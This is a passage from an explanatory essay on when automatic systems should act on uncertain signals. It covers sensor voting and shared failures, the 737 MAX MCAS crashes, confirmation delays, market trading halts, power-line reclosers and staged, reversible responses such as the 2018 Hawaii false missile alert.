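The last row follows from counting pairs. Three sensors form three pairs, and each pair signals falsely with probability *f*². Adding these probabilities triple-counts the case in which all three sensors signal falsely, so the formula subtracts 2*f*³.

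If either of two sensors can trigger the action, missed emergencies become rarer than with a single sensor, but false trips become about twice as common. Requiring both sensors to detect the condition has the opposite effect, while requiring two of three makes both mistakes rarer. In an example from *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, a single sensor fails to respond to 3.3% of real emergencies. That falls to 0.14% when either of two sensors is enough, rises to 6.6% when both are needed, and is 0.43% when two of three are needed. Requiring two of three also makes false trips about 500 times rarer than with one sensor. Kenexis still recommends a single sensor wherever it meets the plant's targets, because it is cheaper and easier to maintain.

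Many nuclear reactors use a variation with four sensors. Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, describes the version in boiling water reactors, called "one out of two taken twice". Two sensors feed channel A and two feed channel B. Either sensor can trip its own channel, but the reactor shuts down only when both channels have tripped. With the 1% figures above, this gives about a 0.04% chance of a false shutdown and a 0.02% chance of a missed shutdown.

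The arrangement also lets workers test a sensor while the reactor is running, since tripping one channel does not stop the reactor. Most sensor faults also trip the channel, so a broken sensor leaves the reactor closer to a shutdown. This suits a reactor because a false trip costs money, while a missed one could damage the core. In a system that launches missiles, the same design would mean that after one sensor broke, a second fault could cause a launch.

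### Faults that sensors share

The formulas assume that sensors fail independently. But sensors of the same model, calibrated by the same technician, can fail together from a shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A widely used model describes this with a single number, β (beta), the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause.

Suppose each of three sensors signals falsely 1% of the time and β is 10%. In the simplest version of the model, a shared cause sets off all three sensors 0.1% of the time, and each sensor signals falsely by itself 0.9% of the time. Under a two-of-three rule, the separate faults produce a false trip with probability 3 × 0.009², or about 0.024%. The shared cause therefore produces about four times as many false trips as the separate faults. Adding more identical sensors cannot bring the total probability of a false trip below 0.1%.

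Bäckström, He and colleagues point out in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (2026) that one component's chance of failing then depends on the state of the others. In this example, once one sensor has signalled falsely, the chance that a second is doing the same is about 11% rather than 1%.

Kenexis's figures match the formulas for sensors that share no causes. If one in ten false signals had a shared cause, the two-of-three system would trip falsely about 50 times as often as the paper's figure, but still only about a tenth as often as a single sensor.

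Field data suggest that engineers have tended to underestimate β. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and recommended values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment. An industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. The estimates are rough, since some installations had no shared failures of a given type and others had many. They also cover only hidden faults that would cause a missed trip. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that false trips may have different shared causes. For instance, a jammed actuator can keep a valve from closing but will not make it close without a command.

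Shared faults also dominate in reactors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1995) estimated that the automatic shutdown system in Westinghouse plants would fail about once in 45,000 demands, and attributed about 95% of that risk to common-cause failures. The commission's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1998) put the share at about 99% for that manufacturer's plants. Both shares come from models built on component records, not from counts of failed shutdowns. They are high partly because redundancy works well against separate faults, which leaves mainly the shared ones.

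Almost half of the Westinghouse estimate came from one pair of circuit cards, one in each half of the system. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at a plant, though staff found the fault before restarting the reactor. The estimated risk falls by about three quarters if an operator can also shut the reactor down by hand, mainly because the manual signal bypasses those cards.

A shared fault can cause either kind of mistake. In guidance on digital equipment, the NRC warns that a hidden design defect may block a safety function or trigger it without a valid demand. Software makes shared faults more likely because three copies of the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment when given the same input. Engineers could usually assume that shared failures in older analogue equipment came from slow processes such as corrosion, but according to an analysis method published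 by the NRC, that assumption does not hold for systems that contain software.

Working sensors can also all give the same false alarm when something else resembles the condition they are meant to detect. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of reflected sunlight that looks like a fire and a real flame from a welder's torch.

The usual remedy is diversity, measuring the same condition in physically different ways, as satellites and radars do for missiles. The rest of the path from sensor to action has to be diverse too, because a single fault there, like the bad chip of June 1980, can undo the benefit of diverse sensors.

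### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, traces both crashes to MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

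MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle as the regulations require when a pilot flying by hand raises the nose steeply. Its proxy signal was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A small vane on each side of the fuselage measured this angle, but MCAS used only one vane on any given flight. On Flight 610 it was using the left vane, which a workshop had miscalibrated during a repair and which read about 21° higher than the right one.

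When the reading was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5° over about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it acted again if the reading was still high. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, two uncorrected activations were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

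Pilots could undo any single activation, but a series of partly corrected ones became irreversible. The captain of Flight 610 countered the movements for several minutes and then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct them enough. Near the end, a pull of 103 pounds on the control column could not hold altitude. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same fault, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it, turned off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely.

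Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", a category that did not require engineers to trace every combination of faults that could cause it. For this rating, Boeing assumed pilots would react within three seconds and fully correct each movement. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce the sensor fault, which would also have set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one.

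In the threshold formula, Boeing's main error concerned L_false. Sensor faults of this kind were rare but well known. KNKT reports 25 activations of the stall warning during or just after take-off on 737s in 17 years, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings, or about one in every ten million flight hours. On older 737s, such a fault shook the control column and disrupted the displays, but on the MAX it also moved the tail. If MCAS missed a real event, the controls would feel lighter than the rules allow, but repeated false activations could crash the aircraft, so the threshold should have been high. Boeing also did not expect crews to encounter MCAS in normal operation, so a high reading was more likely to be false than if the condition were common.

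The redesign of MCAS raised the evidence required for it to act and reduced the harm from a false activation. MCAS now compares the two vanes and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5°, which is in effect a two-of-two rule. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. Both vanes are still the same type and can share a calibration error. The FAA therefore required airlines to test the sensors on every aircraft before it flew again, and the repair manual now includes an independent final check.

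### What a clean record proves

A system that has never tripped falsely may be very reliable, or it may not have run long enough for a false trip to occur. If there have been no false trips in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/*n*. This follows from the chance of *n* trials without a false trip, which is (1 − *q*)ⁿ if the chance in each trial is *q*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have had no complications with a new operation.

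Three hundred clean tests therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. The Soviet Perimeter system has not launched missiles by mistake since it entered service in 1985, but a 41-year record like this is compatible with a risk of up to 7% a year. That limit should be higher if, as is likely, the system has been switched off for most of that time. In the earlier invented example, Perimeter did more good than harm if its risk of misfiring was below 5 in 10,000 a year. Showing from its record alone that the risk is this low would take 6,000 years without a misfire.

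The 737 MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours before the first crash. Even a record with no failures over that time could rule out only failure rates above 6 per million hours. KNKT gives the required limit for a "hazardous" failure as one per ten million hours, and demonstrating that would take 30 million hours without a failure. The long record of the older 737s gave much better evidence about the sensor, but it included no flights with MCAS.

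It is a mistake to use the rule of three's upper limit as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2022), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such limits can backfire when used in later calculations, and write that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose the second and third sensors in a missile warning system each falsely agree once in 1,000 cases, but each has passed only 300 tests, so a cautious analyst uses 1 in 100. The calculated probability of a real attack after both agree is then 9% instead of 91%. The analyst has guarded against false trips by making missed trips more likely, perhaps without intending to.

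Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from everything already known, such as the record of similar equipment. Starting from supposed ignorance still requires a choice, because statisticians have several ways to represent ignorance. After 40 years without an event, two common ones give average risks of 2.4% and 1.2% a year.

### When nobody knows the odds or the losses

An obvious objection is that the figure of one attack in 1,000 years and the loss ratio of 100 are both guesses, since nobody knows how often nuclear attacks happen or how much worse one catastrophe is than another. Putting guesses into a formula can make an arbitrary decision look scientific, and officials can choose guesses that produce the answer they want.

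That is a good reason not to trust a single result, but the calculation can still show which guesses matter. Suppose again that a second and a third sensor agree. If attacks come once in 100 years, the probability that this attack is real is 99.03%, which barely passes the 99.01% threshold. At once in 1,000 years it is 91%, and at once in 10,000 years it is 51%. The decision therefore depends on the attack rate, which nobody can measure, and that is a strong argument against letting a machine make it. The loss ratio matters too. At one attack in 1,000 years, the system should act if a false trip is 10 times worse than a missed attack, but not if it is 11 times worse.

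With a fourth independent sensor in agreement, the probability of a real attack exceeds 99.8% at all three attack rates, so the guess about how often attacks occur hardly affects the result. The decision then depends on whether the sensors are independent. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 false alarms, a single cause, such as a test tape or a software fault, sets off all the additional sensors. At one attack in 1,000 years, the probability of a real attack then cannot rise above about 9%, however many of these sensors agree. Engineers can investigate whether the sensors are independent by tracing cables, comparing designs and looking for shared software, but they have no way to measure the frequency of nuclear war.

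## How long to wait before acting

Waiting is usually the cheapest way to get better evidence, because it needs no extra sensor, but it slows the response to a real emergency. The best waiting time depends heavily on how long false signals last, and designers may know less about that than they think.

### What each extra second is worth

Let τ (the Greek letter tau) be the average length of a transient and *T* the delay. In the simplest model, a transient has the same chance of ending in the next second however long it has already lasted. Its length then follows an exponential distribution, and the share of transients that outlast the delay is

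e^(−*T*/τ)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a sensor picks up 100 transients a year, with an average length of 6 seconds.

| Delay | Share of transients that outlast it | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 a year |
| 5 seconds | 43% | 43 a year |
| 15 seconds | 8.2% | 8 a year |
| 30 seconds | 0.67% | 2 every three years |
| 60 seconds | 0.0045% | 1 in about 220 years |

Every extra 14 seconds makes false trips ten times rarer. To decide when to stop adding seconds, the designer needs four more numbers. Let *N* be the number of transients a year, *L* the loss from a false trip, *r* the number of real events a year, and *c* the damage that each second of waiting adds to a real event. The expected cost per year is

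*r* × *c* × *T* + *N* × *L* × e^(−*T*/τ)

The first term is the damage done while the system waits, and the second is the loss from false trips. Another second of waiting adds *r* × *c* to the first term and takes roughly (*N* × *L* / τ) × e^(−*T*/τ) off the second. The total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

*T* = τ × ln(*N* *L* / (*r* *c* τ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the fraction in brackets is less than 1, the system should act at once.

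If a false trip costs $50,000, a real fire breaks out once every two years, and each second of delay adds $1,000 of damage, the fraction is 5,000,000 / 3,000, or about 1,667, and the best delay is 44.5 seconds. The total cost at that delay is about $25,000 a year. It rises to $30,000 with a 60-second delay and to $49,000 with a 30-second delay, so in this example waiting slightly too long is safer than not waiting quite long enough.

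The loss from a false trip, *L*, is hard to estimate when the action is irreversible, but it has little effect on the best delay. A tenfold increase in *L* adds 14 seconds, and a millionfold increase adds 83. Doubling the average length of a transient from 6 to 12 seconds raises the best delay to 81 seconds.

The formula also assumes that damage builds up steadily. If waiting past some deadline would destroy what the system protects, the wait has to end before that deadline, even if the formula gives a longer delay.

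### False signals that last

In the model, a delay of a minute or two protects against even a catastrophic false trip and does very little harm, but this result depends on leaving out long-lasting false signals. Suppose one of the 100 false signals each year comes from a fault that lasts an hour on average. With a 60-second delay, the system then trips falsely about once a year instead of once in 220 years. Waiting ten minutes reduces this only to about 0.85 false trips a year.

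Waiting a minute removes nearly all the brief false signals, so a false signal still present after that almost certainly comes from the lasting fault. With one real fire every two years, a signal that persists for a minute would have a 99% chance of being real if all false signals were brief. The single lasting fault reduces that chance to 34%.

Lasting faults matter even more when a false trip is very costly. If *L* is $50 million, the best delay is 86 seconds when all false signals are brief, but about 3 hours and 20 minutes when one in 100 is lasting. By then, a real fire would have done $12 million of damage. That delay is too long for a fire system, so the sensible response is to look for a different kind of evidence. An independent sensor that wrongly confirms one lasting fault in 100 would prevent as many false trips as waiting four and a half hours.

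The faulty chip that caused the false missile displays of June 1980 produced persistent false signals. Its first burst lasted six seconds, and a designer who had measured only that burst would have chosen far too short a delay.

### Flickering signals and hysteresis

A confirmation delay needs a rule for deciding when a signal has cleared. Suppose a heat detector starts a 15-second timer when the temperature reaches 60 °C and resets it whenever the reading falls below 60. In a real fire, draughts might make the reading swing between 58 and 62 every few seconds, so the timer would keep restarting and the system would never act.

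Engineers use hysteresis to keep small temperature swings from interrupting the timer. This means using one level to set a trigger and another to clear it. For example, the timer might start at 60 °C but reset only below 50 °C. Many thermostats work the same way, turning the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, for instance, so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every minute.

Hysteresis also makes false signals last longer. If steam briefly heats the detector to 61 °C and the reading then drifts down to 52 °C, the timer keeps running even though 52 °C would not have started it. The gap between the start and reset thresholds should therefore be only slightly wider than the reading's normal fluctuation.

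### Waiting for evidence instead of time

With a fixed delay, the system waits equally long whether the evidence is strong or weak. In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each reading, the system calculates how many times more likely all the readings so far would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. It acts if this ratio rises above an upper limit, stops without acting if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

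If the designer will accept a false-trip chance of *f* and a missed-trip chance of *m*, the limits are approximately

upper limit = (1 − *m*) / *f*  and  lower limit = *m* / (1 − *f*)

Suppose a detector gives one reading a second and signals in 90% of readings during a fire and 10% when there is none. Each signal multiplies the ratio by 9, and each reading without a signal divides it by 9. If *f* is 0.1% and *m* is 1%, the limits are 990 and about 0.01. The system acts when signals outnumber blank readings by four, because 9⁴ is 6,561, and stands down when blank readings outnumber signals by three.

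On average, this test takes about five seconds to act on a fire and less than four to dismiss a false signal. A test with a fixed number of readings would need eight to meet the same targets. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average.

The test can occasionally run for a long time, so a system with a deadline also needs a rule for what to do if the evidence is still unclear when time runs out. A more serious weakness is that the test treats each reading as independent evidence. If steam around the detector causes four signals in four seconds, the test counts them as four separate signs of fire, and the system acts.

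### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

US financial markets provide unusually good data on automatic delays, partly because of the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

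By 2:45:28, buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level. At that moment, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds to prevent a chain reaction among stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. A stop order has no confirmation delay, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. The safeguard halts trading when such a chain would move the price by more than 6 index points, which was a little over half a per cent at the time. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set a new price.

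The futures fell 5.12% in the five minutes before the halt and rose 5% in the ten minutes after it, according to Kyle and Obizhaeva. People disagree about how much the halt contributed to the recovery. CME Group, which owns the exchange, says the pause let traders supply the missing orders and led to the rally. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee also wrote in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that the halt "worked effectively".

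*The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a different paper with the same title, suggests another possible cause of the recovery. As prices fell, reports of trades in a large fund that follows the same index reached the public data feed later and later. Once the reports were 90 seconds late, they were labelled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the data looked wrong and returned when they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this preliminary and accept that the halt may have been necessary but not sufficient.

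Kyle and Obizhaeva offer a third explanation, that very fast selling pushes prices down temporarily and that prices recover once the selling ends. The order's timing doesn't fit this well. The fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the halt and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, so it was selling more than twice as fast while the price was recovering.

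The halt probably helped, since the price began to recover within seconds of it and computerised buyers could respond in that time. But this was a single event, and the labels changed so soon after the halt that timing alone can't separate the effects of the two. A safeguard that operates only after a steep fall will also often come just before a rebound, whether or not it causes one.

The recovery in futures did not immediately reach individual shares. *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"* (Lee, Cheng and Koh, 2011) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent almost two and a half minutes after the halt began. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from where the shares had started, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Lee and colleagues suspect that safeguards that operated at different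 times in different markets made the crash worse. Critics also blamed trading halts for adding to the turmoil in US shares in August 2015 and in Chinese shares in January 2016, though for partly different reasons.

The Advisory Committee also doubted that a five-second halt would be long enough if real news caused a fall. During the crash, many firms had shut down their trading programs until senior staff could check them, and such checks take much longer than five seconds. The committee asked regulators to consider a second, longer halt for when the first does not attract buyers.

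### Fifteen seconds before a pause

The first new safeguard for individual shares had no confirmation delay. From June 2010, a price change of 10% within five minutes paused trading in a share for at least five minutes. One mistaken trade could set off a pause, and the pause continued even if buyers returned at once. The Advisory Committee recommended putting a shorter stage before it, and in 2013 the exchanges began using a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. It works in these steps:

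1. A central computer calculates a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the past five minutes.
2. It sets a price band around the reference price. For shares above $3, this is usually 5% either way for the largest companies and the most traded funds (Tier 1) and 10% for most others (Tier 2).
3. A "limit state" begins if the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest price anyone will pay rises to the top. Trading can continue at the edge of the band but not beyond it.
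4. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at the edge within 15 seconds, the limit state ends.
5. If they don't, trading in that share pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

For a Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25, a limit state begins if the lowest offer falls to $23.75. The reference price changes only if it is at least 30 seconds old and the new average price differs from it by at least 1%. Like hysteresis, these two conditions keep the price band from shifting with every small price movement.

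The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses that year, so about 11% of limit states became pauses. The share was slightly higher in 2024, with 75,217 limit states and 8,787 pauses. The 15-second wait before a pause therefore avoided nearly nine in ten possible pauses in both years.

If the lengths of limit states followed an exponential distribution, the 2025 figures would imply an average of about 7 seconds, and doubling the wait to 30 seconds would have cut the number of pauses from 10,763 to roughly 1,200. Earlier data cast doubt on the exponential assumption. The SEC staff paper *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) found that more than 90% of limit states in 2013 and 2014 ended within five seconds. Under an exponential distribution, at most 0.1% would then last 15 seconds.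 In mid-2014 the actual share was 0.2% for Tier 2, which is fairly close, but 8.8% for Tier 1. The Tier 1 figure represents only about 16 cases, but it suggests that a few limit states were of a different kind that lasted longer.

"Straddle states" provide much stronger evidence. In a straddle state, one of the two best quotes is outside the band and the other is inside, and no time limit applies. Moise and Flaherty counted more than two million in Tier 2 in less than four months, and 98% ended within five seconds. More than 4,000 lasted over 30 minutes, whereas an exponential distribution matching the 98% figure would predict that not one in two million would last even 30 seconds. Fitting the simple formula to a few hundred straddle states would therefore have given badly wrong predictions for the rest.

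### Whether the pauses were needed

A trading pause is meant for a lasting change in a share's value, such as a reaction to news. If the price quickly returns to where it was, a brief shortage of buyers or sellers probably caused the move. Moise and Flaherty found that prices reversed within a minute of reopening after 87% of Tier 1 pauses in mid-2014. Prices reversed that quickly after 46% of Tier 2 pauses and kept moving in the same direction after only 1%. Most of the other Tier 2 pauses involved shares that had hardly been trading.

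Moise and Flaherty conclude that the 15-second wait failed to prevent many pauses caused by temporary shortages. That seems right, although some prices may have recovered because the pause gave buyers time to arrive, so a reversal could mean either that the pause was unnecessary or that it worked.

After the new system replaced the old rule, Tier 1 pauses fell from 0.44 a day to 0.21 in mid-2014. Tier 2 pauses rose from 0.49 a day to 29, partly because the new bands were narrower. The bands also started each day at double width and narrowed at 9:45 a.m., so a quote could end up outside them without changing. Over a third of Tier 2 pauses came in the five minutes after the bands narrowed.

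Another cause was a poor reference price. When a share opened without a trade, the system used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which can be far apart for a rarely traded share. If a share closed at $10 and the only quotes the next morning are a bid of $8 and an offer of $20, the midpoint is $14, and a normal offer of $10 is far below the band. Waiting 15 seconds does not correct the reference price.

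In 2016 the exchanges switched to the previous day's closing price in such cases. Their data showed that this would have avoided most pauses (Federal Register, 2016). Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, found that pauses fell by more than 75% after the change. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed, but the fall was largest for Tier 2 and in the first half-hour of trading, where the old reference price had caused the most trouble. Improving the proxy signal prevented pauses that a longer delay could not have prevented.

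A closing price can go out of date, for example when a company publishes its results in the evening. Exchanges planned to start overnight trading in December 2026, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes their proposal to use two reference prices, the official close and the last sale before 7:45 p.m. The band would run from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a share closed at $50 and its last sale before 7:45 p.m. was at $60, trades could take place from $40 to $72.

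Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found fewer large, short-lived price swings under the system as a whole than when individual shares had no limits. Whether the system also did better than the 2010 rule depended on the method they used.

The right length for a halt can change with technology. Separate rules stop the whole market after a very large fall, and in 2011 the first such halt could still last an hour. The Advisory Committee traced this partly to the time the New York Stock Exchange had needed to reopen in 1987, and suggested cutting the halt to as little as ten minutes. But Moise and Flaherty cite a study of Nasdaq halts in 1997 and 1998, which found that prices were steadier after halts that lasted until the next morning than after five-minute ones.

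### When there are no seconds to spare

On a high-voltage power line, even one second is too long to wait after a short circuit. The current can be many times larger than normal, and heating grows with the square of the current, so ten times the current produces a hundred times the heat. If the fault lasts more than a few tenths of a second, nearby generators may also fall out of step with the rest of the grid. A relay typically detects the fault in about a sixtieth of a second, and the circuit breaker interrupts the current two or three sixtieths of a second after that.

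The formula for the best delay gives the same answer. Suppose a line has five real faults a year, and each second of delay in responding to one costs $10 million. Suppose it also has 20 false signals a year, which last 0.02 seconds on average, and acting on one costs $10,000. Then *r* × *c* × τ is $1 million and *N* × *L* is $200,000, so the relay should act at once. A needless trip is also fairly acceptable because the breaker can automatically close again moments later.

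Engineers compensate for the short time available by using better measurements. In one common design, relays at both ends of the line compare the current flowing in with the current flowing out. These are nearly equal on a healthy line, even during a fault elsewhere, so a large difference is strong evidence of a fault on that line, and the relays can act without waiting. Backup relays further away wait a few tenths of a second to give the nearest breaker time to clear the fault. Many simpler relays act sooner when the current is larger, which resembles Wald's approach of waiting less when the evidence is stronger.

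If an action is irreversible and the deadline is very close, the designer's best option may be to create more time for confirmation, for example by detecting the condition sooner. Some computer rooms have detectors that continuously draw in air and can sense very thin smoke, which may leave minutes to investigate before a fire spreads. The extra sensitivity can also produce more false signals, but there is more time to check them.

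A system can wait longer before acting if something limits the harm during the wait. A data centre with batteries can wait several seconds after losing power before starting its generators, and most brief dips end in that time. Limit Up-Limit Down blocks trades outside the price band throughout its 15-second wait, whereas the 2010 rule could act only after a bad trade had happened.

A country that expects to lose its land-based nuclear missiles within half an hour has only minutes to check a warning, but the crew of a submarine that an enemy cannot find can take days.

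## Staging the action, approving it and keeping a way back

A system can take any reversible step while it waits for better evidence. The designer divides the response into stages, lets weak evidence start the early ones, and requires strong evidence for the stage that passes the commit point.

### Splitting a response into steps

In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines in response to a doubtful warning and later shut them down. An attack would have taken several more steps, and someone could have recalled the aircraft at any point before the last one.

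| Step | What it gains | What it costs if the alarm is false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the engines | A faster departure | Fuel and a disturbed night | Shut them down |
| Take off | The bombers escape destruction on the ground | Fuel, some risk of an accident, and an alarmed enemy | Land |
| Fly towards the target | A shorter flight if the order comes | The same, with a greater chance that the enemy notices | Turn back |
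| Drop the bombs | Retaliation | A nuclear war | Nobody can |

Under the threshold formula, an alarm with a 1% chance of being real can justify the first step, starting the engines, but not the last, dropping the bombs. If failing to start the engines in a real attack would be 10,000 times worse than starting them for nothing, the crews should start them whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.01%. If, as before, a needless strike is 100 times worse than a missed one, they should drop the bombs only when that chance is above 99%.

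Some early steps are harder to undo than they look. An enemy that sees bombers take off may put its own forces on alert, and landing the bombers does not reverse that. Each step also makes the next one quicker and easier to order. The designer should therefore require fresh evidence at each stage. Otherwise crews may take off mainly because the engines are already running, which defeats the purpose of staging.

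### How a recloser tests for a fault

An automatic recloser is a circuit breaker, often on a pole, that protects an overhead power line. Most faults on such lines have a brief cause, such as lightning jumping from the wire to the pole or a branch blowing against the wire, which makes current flow through the air as an arc. The arc can outlast its cause because the current keeps the air hot enough to conduct. It may never go out while the power is on, but cutting the power for half a second usually lets the air cool enough to stop it.

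A typical recloser works like this:

1. It detects an abnormally large current and opens within a few hundredths of a second.
2. After half a second or so, it closes again. If the current is now normal, customers have seen their lights flicker and nothing more happens.
3. If the fault is still there, the recloser opens again, waits longer, and makes another attempt.
4. After three or four openings it locks out, which means that it stays open until a person resets it.

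The later openings are often slower so that a fuse on a side branch has time to melt first, which cuts off a few houses instead of the whole line.

If a line had 100 faults a year, of which 80 cleared after the first opening, 10 after the second and 2 after the third, the recloser would lock out for the remaining 8. A breaker that did not reclose would cut customers off all 100 times, each time until a crew arrived.

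Cutting the current protects the line at once, and restoring it, called reclosing, shows whether the fault was temporary. Few other triggered systems can test their alarm so easily, but the test can do harm. If the fault remains, reclosing sends another surge through the equipment and can throw sparks from a fallen wire. Utilities in California therefore switch automatic reclosing off in fire weather and accept longer outages. Operators also seldom reclose underground cables automatically, because a fault there nearly always means permanent damage.

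### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why an irreversible step should have to meet a higher standard than a reversible one, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. An owner who preserves the area can still develop it later, but cannot undo development. If more information will arrive in the meantime, a simple comparison of expected values favours development too often, because it leaves out the value of being able to act on that information. Arrow and Fisher called this "quasi-option value", and it exists even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

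Here is an example with invented numbers. A quick test suggests that a flock of chickens has bird flu, and there is a 60% chance that the test is right. Culling the flock today prevents $100,000 of losses on neighbouring farms if it is infected, but wastes $100,000 worth of birds if it is healthy. A laboratory will give a definite answer tomorrow, but the virus may spread overnight, so culling an infected flock then would prevent only $70,000 of losses.

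| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never cull | | $0 |
| Cull today | 0.6 × $100,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cull tomorrow, whatever the laboratory finds | 0.6 × $70,000 − 0.4 × $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Cull tomorrow only if the flock is infected | 0.6 × $70,000 | $42,000 |

Waiting is better than culling today only because the farmer will know tomorrow whether the flock is infected. If the farmer had to decide on today's evidence alone, culling today would be the best choice.

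This result holds under fairly large changes in the numbers. Waiting remains better as long as a late cull prevents more than about $33,000 of losses. The farmer should cull today only if the chance of infection is above 77%, compared with 50% if there were no laboratory. The laboratory has to be right about 73% of the time for waiting to be better.

A staged response is worth even more. If a strict quarantine tonight costs $5,000 and keeps the virus on the farm, a cull tomorrow still prevents the full $100,000 of losses. The plan is then worth 0.6 × $100,000 − $5,000, or $55,000.

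The argument for waiting fails when delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the virus could reach wild birds overnight, a late cull might prevent only $30,000 of losses. Waiting would then be worth $18,000, and the farmer should cull today. Economists have had the same dispute about climate policy, because nobody can recover the money spent on a power station that turns out to be unnecessary, but carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries. Waiting also has no advantage if the information will arrive after the deadline or could not change the decision.

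### What a way back needs

A designer who counts on reversing a step has to make sure that the reversal will work on the day. That leads to five requirements:

1. Somebody has tested the way back recently, from start to finish. A backup that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be useless.
2. A named person on duty owns it, and has the passwords and the authority to use it without asking anyone.
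3. It works within a stated time, which is shorter than the time the harm takes to become permanent. If a bank can recall a payment for only an hour, a daily check for errors comes too late.
4. Stopping the action takes fewer approvals than starting it.
5. The authority to act expires. If a manager approves a shutdown at noon on the basis of noon's readings, a program that freezes and resumes at midnight should have to ask again.

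The fourth requirement greatly affects how often an attempt to stop the action fails. Suppose two officers are each out of reach one time in ten, independently of each other. The attempt fails 19% of the time if it needs both officers, but only 1% of the time if either can act alone. Letting one person abort also lets a confused or hostile person block a response that people need, so it suits systems in which a false trip is worse than a missed one. Where a missed trip is worse, one person's abort might only pause the action for a minute, unless a second person agrees to stop it.

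### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018 an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. A person, not a sensor, set off the alert, but the agency then had the same problem as the owner of any automatic system that has acted by mistake. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the official timeline from the FCC, the US communications regulator.

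| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | A supervisor starts an unannounced drill by telephone. The recording contains both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and "this is not a drill". |
| 8:07 | A warning officer, who later reports having heard only the second phrase, sends a live alert. |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds the alert, the first sign in the room that it has reached the public. |
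| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission of the alert. |
| 8:20 | It posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat. |
| 8:24 | The governor, who had not known his Twitter password, repeats the message. |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems. |
| 8:30 | They telephone FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Once they get through, everyone agrees within 45 seconds. |
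| 8:31 | An official begins to prepare the correction. |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out. |

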